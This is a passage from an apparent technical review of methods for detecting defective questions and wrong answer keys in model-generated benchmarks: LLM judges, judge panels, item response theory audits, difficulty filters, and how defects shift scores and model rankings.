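The judge did nearly as well on the exams as on the benchmarks. Its kappa was lower on the exams mainly because violations were rarer, so false alarms made up more of its flags. A builder whose drafts are mostly sound should expect results closer to those in the exam column. The 67% may also be too high, because Balepur and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the benchmark cases, taking up to ten that it flagged and up to ten that it passed for each rule and dataset. Such a sample probably underrepresents faults that models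 tend to miss.

The averages also hide large differences between rules. Command R, the best open-weight judge, had a kappa of 0.94 for spotting "none of the above", 0.74 for options in the wrong order, 0.35 for unclear language and 0.26 for the single-best-answer rule. It did best on faults that a simple program could find, and poorly on those that make an item invalid. BenchMarker uses a stronger model for the single-best-answer rule, but the difficulty probably isn't specific to Command R, since deciding whether a distractor is also right requires knowledge of the subject.

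The confidence scores could help builders decide which verdicts to recheck. In the 31% of cases where Command R gave a confidence of 10, its kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.67. Balepur and colleagues suggest passing cases with a confidence below 9 to a stronger model. But kappa may have risen partly because Command R is most confident about the easy rules. If so, a high score would be little help in judging whether an item has two right answers.

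*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a much better result. OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a human-written set of school mathematics problems, along with their answer keys and several models' answers. Of the questions it called invalid, 98% were invalid. But about 93% of the invalid questions had a grading problem, such as software rejecting a right answer in an unexpected format. Only about one in 30 was ambiguous and one in 30 had a wrong key, so the test provides very little evidence of how well o1 finds those defects.

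### Comparing the key with the passage

A judge that has the source passage can check whether the key follows from it. The judge breaks the key into claims, looks for passage text relevant to each one, and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It then does the same for each distractor, because a supported distractor may be a second right answer.

In the invented passage about drug X, the average illness fell from 12 days to 8, so the passage supports the key "4 days" but not "6 days". The key "Drug X shortened illness by 4 days" is harder to judge because the passage has no comparison group, and something other than the drug could have caused the fall. A strict judge would call that key unsupported, but a lenient one would accept it.

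*ActuBench*, a set of model-written questions for actuaries, uses a version of this check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the questions from another model's notes on Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's o3 then reviews each question along with the notes, the key and Sonnet's explanation of the key. It looks for a key that conflicts with the notes, a missing assumption, or a second reading of the question that would make another answer right. After Sonnet adds distractors, o3 checks the four options together. Including the explanation makes errors in the reasoning easier to find, but a fluent explanation might also lead o3 to accept a bad key.

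Builders can also use the comparison to choose which items people should review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examines datasets for testing whether a source supports a claim. Model judges flagged 344 of the 1,749 cases because the recorded label looked doubtful. People reviewed only those 344 and classed 159 as ambiguous. This saves a lot of work but misses any errors in the other 1,405 cases.

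The comparison is weak at detecting missing context, because the judge can use the passage to fill in what the question leaves out. A builder who plans to withhold the passage during testing therefore needs another check in which the judge doesn't see it either.

### Answering with and without the passage

Instead of asking for an opinion about the item, a builder can give a model the question and options, without marking the key, and see what it picks. It answers once with the passage and once without. Comparing the two results gives some indication of what is wrong:

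| | Picks the key without the passage | Misses the key without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks the key with the passage** | The key is probably supported. The answer may also be common knowledge, memorized or easy to guess. | The key is probably supported, and the passage is needed. If test-takers won't have it, the question may lack context or may just be hard. |
| **Misses the key with the passage** | The key may come from outside the passage or contradict it. The model may also have guessed correctly or misread the passage. | The key may be wrong or unsupported, or the question unanswerable. The item may also be valid but too hard for this model. |

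No cell proves that a question is defective, and even the top-left cell can contain defective questions. If two options are equally correct, the model may happen to pick the keyed one both times.

Repeating the question helps rule out lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of picking the key, but only about a 5% chance of picking it in at least three of four independent tries. Repeated answers from one model aren't really independent, though, because a model that slightly favors one option will tend to keep choosing it.

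A model's correct answer without the passage does not by itself show that a question is defective. In a knowledge test, the builder wants to measure whether the model can answer this way. Even in a reading test, a question about a passage on France may have an answer, Paris, that most people already know. Such a question measures reading poorly, but it is clear and its answer key is correct.

A model may also work out what a question is about from its options. Balepur and colleagues tested this by showing models only the options. In one example, the options are a soda can and three things that are hard to recycle: Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is about recycling and answer that question, which takes some of the knowledge that the item is meant to test.

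To distinguish shortcuts from cases where a model works out the missing question, Balepur and colleagues had three models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A judge compared the guess with the real question. For TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models chose the keyed answer without seeing the question in 83% of items. After the researchers excluded items where the models had also worked out the question, only 6% counted as shortcuts.

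Benchmark builders can make opposite decisions based on the same solver results. A builder checking validity would keep a question that a model answers correctly with its sources, but Lee and colleagues discard such questions from DRBENCHER because they want hard ones.

People can also do this check. For SoMBench, a model-written test of social reasoning described in *ZenGen* (2026), 15 students with a background in psychology answered the questions before seeing the keys, then examined each key and the reasoning behind it. Two students reviewed each item independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Of 3,484 items, 3,034 passed, three could not be fixed and the rest needed changes. Answering before seeing the keys helped expose ambiguous wording and unsupported keys, which are easier to miss when reviewers already know the "right" answer.

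### Filtering cheap drafts

A filter can be useful even if many of its verdicts are wrong. Harris and colleagues tested their filter on 150 draft questions from an early version of the PubHealthBench pipeline, which they chose because it produced more faults. Human experts had labelled about 16% of the drafts invalid. The judge, Llama-3-70B, flagged 44% of all the drafts, and removing those would in theory have reduced the share of invalid drafts to about 8%.

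Those percentages correspond to roughly 24 invalid drafts, 66 flagged drafts and 84 left, about 7 of them invalid. The judge caught around 17 of the 24 invalid drafts but also rejected about 49 of the 126 valid ones, so roughly three out of four rejections were mistakes. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. With 7 invalid items out of 84, the true rate after filtering could plausibly be from 4% to 16%, and at 16% the filter would not have lowered the rate at all.

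Harris and colleagues want the filter to have high recall, meaning that it catches most of the invalid drafts, because any it misses stay in the benchmark. They accept low precision, meaning that many of the drafts it rejects are valid, because they can easily generate as many replacements as they like.

Suppose 160 of 1,000 drafts are defective, and a judge rejects 60% of the defective drafts and 15% of the sound ones.

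- It rejects 96 of the 160 defective drafts, leaving 64.
- It rejects 126 of the 840 sound drafts, leaving 714.
- Of the 778 drafts that remain, 64 are defective, or 8.2%.

More generally, if *d* is the defect rate before filtering, *s* the share of defective drafts that the judge rejects and *f* the share of sound drafts that it rejects, the defect rate afterwards is

*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

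*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses an equivalent formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct when one model checks another's solutions. Changing the judge's two rates shows why its accuracy can mislead:

| Judge | Defective drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Correct verdicts | Drafts left | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 84% | 1,000 | 16.0% |
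| The example above | 60% | 15% | 81% | 778 | 8.2% |
| Stricter | 80% | 40% | 63% | 536 | 6.0% |

The strict judge leaves the cleanest set of questions, even though it gives the fewest correct verdicts. The judge with the most correct verdicts rejects nothing. The strict judge is the best choice if drafts are easy to produce, but throwing away 336 good ones would be hard to justify if an expert had written each draft.

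A strict filter has drawbacks even when drafts are easy to generate. In the calculation, the rejected sound drafts are a random selection, but a judge probably rejects more of the difficult and unusual ones, which it is less able to follow. Generating more drafts restores the number of items but not necessarily their difficulty or range of topics. Harris and colleagues also had a fixed set of passages, so if the judge rejects both drafts from a passage, the test doesn't cover that piece of guidance unless someone generates more questions about it.

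### When the writer is also the checker

A model that writes a wrong key because it has learned something false will probably also approve the key when asked to check it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when models graded other models' answers. Judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. In some cases, they inflated scores more for models from the same company. PubHealthBench's filter may have this weakness, since Llama 3.3 wrote the questions and Llama 3 checked them.

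*ActuBench* uses models from different companies to write and check its questions. On first reading, o3 flagged more than three in five of Claude's questions and just under half of its sets of distractors. In preliminary tests where the same model wrote and checked the items, the checker flagged far fewer. *ActuBench* attributes the difference to blind spots shared by writer and checker, which is plausible. However, o3 may be a stricter judge, and the paper reports no human review of the flags. If many were false alarms, the higher flag rate would not show that o3 was a better checker. Having Claude and o3 each judge both models' drafts, with experts labelling a sample, would show whether the difference comes from o3's strictness or from using a different model to check.

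Lee and colleagues report a related test for DRBENCHER. One model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the benchmark's questions, checks them for ambiguity and runs the difficulty filter. They reran the difficulty filter on the same questions with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The original filter kept 113 questions and the Llama filter kept 193. Both filters kept 89 of the same questions, which is 79% of the smaller set, and all 89 had the same key under both. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of filter model affects how hard the benchmark is, but not which questions or answers are valid.

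The overlap is partial evidence that the selection doesn't depend entirely on one model's quirks. The keys had to match because a program calculates each one before the filter runs, so their agreement adds no evidence. The test also left the validity checks unchanged. In both versions, gpt-oss-120b judged whether its own questions were ambiguous, and 24 ambiguous questions still reached the human reviewers of the full benchmark. A more direct test would replace the model that checks for ambiguity and have people compare the defect rates of the resulting sets. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a judge from another model family to catch invented clues.

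Using another company's model doesn't help if both models lack the same information. Any judge that reads the passage first may overlook context missing from the question, whoever trained it. Giving the original model the passage may correct an error that another model would also make without it.

### What a panel adds

Using several judges is a common way to reduce the effect of one model's mistakes, but how much it helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. In the invented example, 64 defective and 714 sound drafts remained after one judge. A second judge with the same rates and independent errors would reduce the defect rate from 8.2% to 4.0%. But if the second judge also missed all 64 defective drafts and rejected another 15% of the sound ones, the defect rate would rise to 9.5%.

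Real judges are somewhere in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. The panel's votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Neither study used test items, so the exact numbers may not apply to checking benchmarks.

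Correlated errors limit the benefit of a large panel of judges. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula makes *n* judges equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five.

Choosing judges from different companies is a reasonable precaution against shared errors, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that model family, prompt style and training seed don't fully explain these errors. Still, errors were more correlated between two judges that differed only in their training seed (0.36 to 0.39) than between the average pair of different models (0.24). For BenchMarker's writing rules, the best panel of three open-weight judges reached a kappa of 0.391, barely above Command R's 0.376 alone.

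The voting rule matters as well. Suppose three judges with independent errors each reject 60% of defective drafts and 15% of sound ones:

| Rule for rejecting a draft | Defective drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Defect rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two judges object | 65% | 6% | 6.7% |
| Any judge objects | 94% | 39% | 1.9% |

A majority vote mainly keeps sound drafts from being rejected, so it suits builders who can't easily replace them. Rejecting a draft after any objection, as ClaimDB's builders do, works when new drafts are easy to generate. The result in the second row would be less impressive if the judges' errors were correlated, because all three would miss some of the same defects.

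*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses fact-checking cases in which judges without a source may all accept the same false claim. It estimates when a panel's agreement is risky and checks those accepted claims against the source. A benchmark builder could similarly focus extra checks on items that every judge passed, particularly when none of the judges had the passage.

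## What do models' answers reveal about broken questions?

Judges look for defects by reading an item. Builders can also look for them in models' answers, which every evaluation already produces. A response matrix is a table of which test-takers matched the key on which items. When it includes enough models, a wrong key often leaves a recognizable pattern.

When a strong model misses an item, the item may be hard or the answer key may be wrong. Both explanations remain possible even if every strong model misses it. Looking at which answers the models chose instead often helps to distinguish between the two.

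### Hard or broken?

In this invented example, five models answer three items, and the key is A each time:

| Item | Weakest model | Second | Third | Fourth | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | D | A | A |
| 2 | C | D | B | D | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | B | B |

The first item is hard but probably sound, because the two strongest models' answers match the key. The five models' answers to the second item are scattered, as they would be if all the models were guessing. That item may be too hard for all of them, or it may depend on a missing table.

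The third item is the suspicious one. The three strongest models all choose B, and the only model to match the key is the weakest, which may have guessed. Models that don't know an answer would rarely choose the same wrong option by chance. The three might agree because B is correct, or because it is a very tempting wrong answer, which benchmark builders try to write. Agreement on an answer other than the key is therefore a reason to review the item, but it doesn't prove that the item is broken.

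### Item response theory

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, turns this comparison into a calculation. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In the version with two parameters per item, the probability that a test-taker matches the key is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

When ability equals the item's difficulty, *b*, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that probability rises with ability. If *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, a test-taker with ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly and one with ability 2 has an 88% chance. If *a* is only 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the item is much less useful for telling who is stronger.

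Abilities have no natural unit, so analysts usually set their average to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. They estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from the response matrix. This works only if most of the answer keys are right, because a model gets a high ability estimate by matching the keys.

The two-parameter curve always runs from 0% to 100%, which doesn't suit multiple choice, where a weak test-taker can guess. A third parameter, *c*, sets the level at the bottom of the scale, and a fourth, *d*, sets the level at the top:

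P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

For a sound item, *d* should be close to 1, perhaps slightly lower because even excellent test-takers slip. If the key is wrong, *d* should be close to 0, because the stronger a model is, the more reliably it chooses the right answer and so misses the key. An item with two equally good answers should level off around one half. The next table shows all three cases for a four-option item with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.25:

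| Ability | Sound item (*d* = 1) | Two right answers (*d* = 0.5) | Wrong key (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| 1 | 63% | 38% | 13% |
| 2 | 91% | 47% | 3% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 0% |

Weak models match the key about a quarter of the time in every column. Only strong models' answers distinguish the items, so a panel of weak models would help little in finding wrong keys.

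### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the four-parameter curve to look for wrong answer keys in seven existing benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items, leaving out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers nearly duplicated another's. The models date from 2023 to 2026 and range from very small to the strongest available.

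About 70% of the items come from preference benchmarks, in which the test-taker sees two or four replies to a prompt and picks the best. The rest are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. Language models wrote the distractors for the mathematics questions and many of the replies, but most of the items were not generated from source documents.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities, using only the items on which generally stronger models did better. This kept most of the bad keys from distorting the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted a curve to each item separately.

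Searching for broken items by their low *d* is difficult because the fitted values were hard to rank. Of the 19,164 items in the analysis, 12,357 had a *d* above 0.999. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. One item with a wrong key got a *d* of 0.73, though the stronger models did worse on it.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted every item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, leaving the other three parameters free. Their indicator is the difference in fit:

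Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1).

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve gives the observed answers a higher probability. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better.

Suppose six models answer an item, and only the weakest and the third-weakest match the key. A falling curve might give the models, from weakest to strongest, chances of 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of matching it. The probability of the observed pattern is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.082. The best rising curve (*d* = 1) would be flat at one third for all six models and rise only beyond the strongest, so the probability would be (1/3)<sup>2</sup> × (2/3)<sup>4</sup> = 0.022. The indicator is the difference between the logarithms divided by the number of models, (ln 0.082 − ln 0.022) / 6 = 0.22, so the item goes on the list for review.

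If an item is too hard for every model, they all match the key at about the guessing rate. Both curves can be flat over the panel's range of abilities, so they fit equally well and the indicator stays near zero. Unlike a count of misses, the method can therefore distinguish a wrong key from an item on which every model is guessing.

### How many of the flags were right

Land and Bikel ranked the items by Δℓ and compared the ranking with reference labels. Of the top 200 items, 95% had a wrong key according to those labels. That figure leaves out items labelled "subjective", meaning either answer was acceptable. 874 items had a positive Δℓ, and 81% of them were labelled wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items.

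These rates imply that the indicator found only a little over half of the suspected faults. About 710 of the flagged items were labelled as faulty, but 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is another 550. The flagged items make a good review list, but unflagged items may still be faulty.

The reference labels also came from a model. GPT-5.4 was given each item with up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the most popular alternative, then judged which answer was right. If strong models make the same mistake, they will disagree with a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well reject the key too. The false alarm would then count as a success. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but this check doesn't address errors that GPT-5.4 shares with the other models. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-scoring items by hand and found that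 GPT-5.4 detected many real failures, though it sometimes upheld a key when the item had no single best answer.

A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models miss them, does nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Disagreement between strong models and the key evidently provides most of the signal, and the curves mainly improve the ranking.

The advantage of the curves also depends on having many models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller panels covering the same range of abilities, and measured precision in the top 100:

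| Models in the panel | Curve comparison | Misses by the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

A builder who tests a new benchmark on ten models might as well count how many of them miss each question instead of fitting curves. With only seven models, the count includes all of them rather than the ten strongest, and it still does slightly better than fitting curves.

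### Where the wrong keys came from

Faults most often came from a rule that assigned the answer keys mechanically. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a good reply with one that contains a planted error, and the rule marks the reply without the error as correct. In the "hard" version, the good reply is shortened, while the faulty one is long and detailed. One prompt asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The reply marked correct restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, but the other reply contains a working program. In the hard version, 32% of the chat items had a positive score, compared with under 1% of the school mathematics items from GSM8K.

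Other faults came from older benchmarks. In one MMLU-Pro question, a hawk drops its prey from 180 metres, and the test-taker must calculate the length of the prey's curved path. The correct answer, 209.1 metres, is one of the ten options, but the key is 198.7. Land and Bikel trace the error to MMLU-Pro's conversion of the original problem to ten options. JudgeBench, a later preference benchmark, reused the key. It presents two worked solutions, one reaching 198.7 and the other 202.7, and records the first as better, though both are wrong.

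A third group of items had no single best answer, such as a mathematics question with two options that differ only by a space in the formatting code. These tended to rank lower, which is consistent with the curves. Strong models split between two equally good answers, so the share matching the key levels off in the middle instead of falling towards zero.

This makes the method less useful for model-written multiple-choice tests. The invalid items that reviewers found in PubHealthBench usually had a distractor as good as the key, and a test designed to detect falling curves is less sensitive to that flaw. If every strong model chooses the keyed option, the responses won't reveal the second right answer.

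Some defects have little effect on models' answers. A question may refer to a missing table but have three absurd distractors, so every strong model still picks the key. In a reading test, the passage may not support the key, but models that already know the fact will still choose it. Models can also match a wrong key because they learned it in training, and one model in the panel matched the suspect keys unusually often.

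### When strong models are wrong together

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, shows how the indicator can mislead. Two other experts had to answer each question correctly before it was included. Land and Bikel assumed that every answer key was correct, because checking the keys requires specialist knowledge. Six of the 165 questions still had a positive score.

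One of the six questions asks which of four problems in genomics are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. The key lists two. The leading alternative adds a third, a mismatch between files that write a chromosome's name with the prefix "chr" and files that leave it out. This answer is tempting because the mismatch is a real problem. The key presumably omits the mismatch because it tends to cause an obvious failure.

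On questions like this, weak models choose almost at random and sometimes match the key. Stronger models have enough knowledge to favor a particular distractor, so agreement with the key falls as ability increases, just as it would if the key were wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that responses alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Nobody rechecked the six keys for this study, so some may be wrong.

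A large panel doesn't rule this out, because models with similar training can all repeat the same mistake, as panels of judges do.

### Questions that every model missed

The curves can't help with items on which all the models give the same answer, because those items don't show which model is stronger. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of these before fitting. Most were items that every model got right, but 27 were items that every model got wrong except the reward models, which are trained to score replies. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 by hand and classified 22 as having a wrong key and five as subjective.

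A larger audit, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), compared twelve models from six providers on 3,076 questions from four existing medical benchmarks. These are exam-style questions and questions about research abstracts, not questions that a model generated from documents. All twelve models answered 1,448 of the questions correctly, and all twelve missed 107.

On 94 of those 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. One is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage everyday activities, is "alone" an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no".

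Part of this agreement could be chance, particularly in PubMedQA, which supplied 42 of the 107 questions. Its only answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe", so a model that disagrees with the key has two choices left. If twelve models picked between them at random, at least eight would agree about 39% of the time. For a four-option question, which leaves three choices, the figure is about 6%. At these rates, chance would produce agreement on about 20 of the 107 questions. The actual number is far higher, so the models must have shared either a sound objection to the key or a mistake.

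To find out which, Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of 612 questions. These were the 107, 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 controls that all twelve models had answered correctly. They gave the auditor each question with its options and key, but not its group or the models' answers. The auditor answered each question itself before rating the key. A second review, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined every flagged key, and they kept a flag only if that review also rejected the key.

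| Group | Questions | Flags upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models correct | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |

Of the auditor's 136 flags, 125 stood. Only 22 of these were for keys judged plainly wrong in the audit. Another 37 were for questions with an equally good alternative answer, 63 for ambiguous or otherwise flawed questions, and three for outdated keys.

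One question that all the models missed refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include. Generators produce the same defect when they work from plain text. Another question was missing part of its wording because of typing errors, so the keyed option no longer made sense.

Once all twelve models had missed a question, agreement among their answers added surprisingly little evidence that the question was defective. The auditor's flag was upheld for 59 of the 94 questions with strong agreement (63%) and for six of the other 13 (46%). The second group is so small that the difference could easily be chance. A reviewer should probably look at every question that all the models miss, whether or not their answers agree.

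The auditor was also a model, and no clinician checked its flags. Hiding the twelve models' answers kept it from following the majority, but it may still share their mistakes because it learned from similar training data. The clean result on the 60 controls shows that the auditor accepts easy, sound questions, since even the weakest model got those right, but not how often it rejects correct keys that differ from strong models' answers. A fairer control would be a set of difficult questions whose keys specialists had confirmed.

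Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions, and every model's accuracy rose by two to three points. Much of that rise is automatic, since removing 65 questions that no model answered correctly raises a score of 87% by about 1.9 points. The order of the models stayed the same, except that two tied models were no longer tied.

### How a difficulty filter gathers defects

A difficulty filter like DRBENCHER's, which keeps only the draft questions that a model answers incorrectly, also selects broken questions along with hard ones. Broken questions can make up a large share of the questions kept even when few drafts are defective.

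Suppose 500 of 10,000 draft items, or 5%, are defective, and a model matches the key on 90% of the sound items and 30% of the defective ones. The model misses 950 of the 9,500 sound items and 350 of the 500 defective ones. If a builder keeps only the 1,300 items the model missed, 27% of them are defective.

If *q* is the defect rate before filtering, *s* the share of sound items on which the model matches the key and *w* the same share for defective items, the rate afterwards is

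*q*(1 − *w*) / [*q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)].

The effect grows as models improve. In the next table, the drafts are the same and the model still matches the key on 30% of the defective items, but its accuracy on the sound ones varies:

| Sound items answered correctly | Items kept | Defective share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,150 | 8% |
| 90% | 1,300 | 27% |
| 98% | 540 | 65% |

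A filter that removes the questions a model answers correctly may do little harm with a weak model but ruin a benchmark with a strong one. The strong model answers nearly all the sound questions, so most of those left are ones it missed because they were defective.

The medical audit found a similar gradient in real questions. The auditor rejected 61% of the answer keys for questions that all twelve models missed, so a "hard" test built from those questions would contain mostly rejected keys. The exact figure depends on the auditor, but the rejection rate was much lower in the easier groups.

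A human check of model-written items supports the same conclusion. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests how well models judge conversations. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one of them. The model being tested must identify the better conversation, the turn containing the flaw and the flaw's type. After automatic checks and the removal of pairs on which all the judges agreed, 703 pairs remained.

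Tang and colleagues labelled a random sample of 120 pairs by hand and found 17 (14%) with a wrong or ambiguous key. Some of these pairs had more than one flaw, or a flaw that fitted two types. The problems were concentrated among the pairs that the tested judges found hardest. The team therefore dropped the hardest 5% of pairs from the published benchmark, along with the 17 they had found.

That cut can't have removed all the defects. At a rate of 14%, the 583 pairs outside the sample would include about 83 problem cases, but the cut removed only 34 pairs. Even if all 34 were faulty, roughly 50 faulty pairs would remain among the 652 published. A larger cut would remove more of them but also discard the sound pairs that best separate the strongest judges. Restoring the hardest 5% barely changed the ranking of the judges.

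Tang and colleagues offer a second, weaker piece of evidence. They trained a small model on pairs from different levels of difficulty, then tested it on pairs that people had confirmed as sound. Training on pairs from the easiest 60% gave more than twice the score of training on the same number from the hardest 20%. Faulty keys may explain the gap, but a small model may also learn less from hard pairs even when their keys are right.

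The problem can build on itself when a generator uses hard items as models for new ones. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems for training, not for a benchmark. They had a small model attempt each problem 16 times and measured difficulty by the share of attempts that matched the intended answer. The system dropped problems that the model solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. The lower cutoff removes many impossible problems.

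Havrilla and colleagues report that, among the problems that passed, the harder ones were more likely to have faulty reasoning in their intended solutions. Some versions of the system repeatedly based new problems on the hardest surviving ones, and invalid problems tended to produce more invalid problems. Models trained on the resulting problems did slightly worse than models trained on problems derived only from the original, human-written set. Havrilla and colleagues suggest invalid problems as a possible cause. They also found that harder training problems were useful overall, so some invalid examples may be tolerable in training, whereas each one in a benchmark lowers the score of a test-taker who answers correctly.

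Asking a generator for harder questions carries a similar risk, even without a filter. For BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues had models write 16,669 items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. They set quotas for five levels of difficulty and asked for some "adversarial" items, designed to expose weaknesses but still fair. Automatic checks, including a judge that looked for ambiguity and wrong keys, rejected 1,776 items. The published counts give these rejection rates by the difficulty that the generator declared:

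| Declared difficulty | Items written | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2,272 | 4% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 11% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16% |
| 5 (hardest) | 1,554 | 20% |

The checks also rejected 19% of the adversarial items, compared with 8% of the standard ones. Generators probably make more mistakes on difficult questions, but the judge may also wrongly reject more of them because it can't follow them. A human audit doesn't settle this. Two people reviewed 146 items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five, but their agreement rate implies that they agreed on only one of those five.

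Zheng and colleagues also relate defects to discrimination, which they measure as the correlation between matching the key on one item and doing well on the rest. They report a correlation of about −0.62 between rejection rate and average discrimination, and conclude that many tests that seem hard are hard because of ambiguous or invalid items.

This correlation is much less informative than it sounds, because it compares six generators, not thousands of items. Each generator contributes one rejection rate and one average discrimination, and GPT-5-mini has both the lowest rejection rate and the highest discrimination. Without GPT-5-mini, the correlation is only about −0.15. On the English computer science items, for which Zheng and colleagues used eight generators, it is about 0.04. The averages also cover only items that passed the checks, so they don't measure how the rejected items would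 have performed.

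## How do defects change scores and rankings?

Even a carefully reviewed benchmark contains some broken items. Their effect on a model's score depends on how many there are and how often the model's answers match their answer keys anyway.

### The score as a weighted average

Let *r* be the defect rate, *s* the model's accuracy on sound items, and *g* the share of defective items on which it matches the key. The observed accuracy is

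A = (1 − *r*)*s* + *rg*.

For PubHealthBench, with *r* = 5.5%, *s* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 (a guess between two good options), this gives 0.945 + 0.0275, or about 97%, the ceiling Harris and colleagues estimated. The models they tested matched the key on 60% of the invalid items on average, which would raise the ceiling to 98%.

The formula can also roughly correct a published score. GPT-4.5 scored 92.5% on the full benchmark. If it matched 60% of the defective keys, its accuracy on the sound items was (0.925 − 0.033) / 0.945 = 94.4%, so the defects lowered its score by about two points.

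Subtracting *s* from both sides gives A − *s* = *r*(*g* − *s*), so defects lower a model's score only if it does worse on the defective items than on the sound ones. Strong models nearly always do worse on them, but weak models may not, because they can guess between two good options as well as strong models can. Defects therefore tend to narrow the gap between the scores of strong and weak models.

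Defects also make progress near the top of the scale harder to see. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on sound items from 2% to 1%, while *r* stays at 5.5% and *g* at 50%. The observed error rate falls only from 4.6% to 3.7%, because defective items contribute 2.75 points in both cases. They then account for about three quarters of the new model's recorded errors.

### When two models change places

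The difference between two models' scores is

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − *r*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + *r*(*g*₁ − *g*₂).

If both models match defective keys at the same rate, the second term is zero. The defects then shrink the gap slightly but leave the order alone. If the rates differ, the weaker model can come out ahead, as in this invented example with *r* = 5.5%:

| Model | Accuracy on sound items | Defective keys matched | Score |
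|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.0% | 40% | 92.0% |
| Second | 94.5% | 60% | 92.6% |

The second model overtakes the first whenever the first model's lead on sound items is smaller than *r* / (1 − *r*) times the difference in *g*. The next table applies this to three defect rates from earlier sections. The RankJudge rate comes from the audit of its pairs before the final clean-up.

| Defect rate | Highest score if *g* = 50% | Highest score if *g* = 0 | Lead that a 20-point difference in *g* cancels |
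|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (PubHealthBench) | 97% | 94.5% | 1.2 points |
| 14% (RankJudge) | 93% | 86% | 3.3 points |
| 24% (DRBENCHER) | 88% | 76% | 6.3 points |

The *g* = 0 column suits tests in which the model must write a number or a phrase, because its answer will rarely match a wrong key by chance.

PubHealthBench has too few defective questions to explain a large lead. People with a search engine and about two minutes per question scored 88% on a sample of its questions, 4.5 percentage points below GPT-4.5. For defects alone to produce that lead, GPT-4.5's rate of agreement with the defective answer keys would have to be about 80 percentage points higher than the people's.

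### Noise and bias

Differences in *g* can be random or systematic. If two models each choose at random between two good options, both have an expected *g* of 50%, but one will be luckier. A 200-item test with a 5.5% defect rate has 11 defective items, and the standard deviation of the resulting gap between the two scores is about 1.2 points. A larger benchmark reduces this noise, to about 0.2 points for 8,090 items. Rerunning the same questions may not help much, because a model that slightly prefers one of the two options will tend to choose it again. Noise also makes items worse at separating strong models from weak ones, though BenchBench's evidence for this rests on only six generators.

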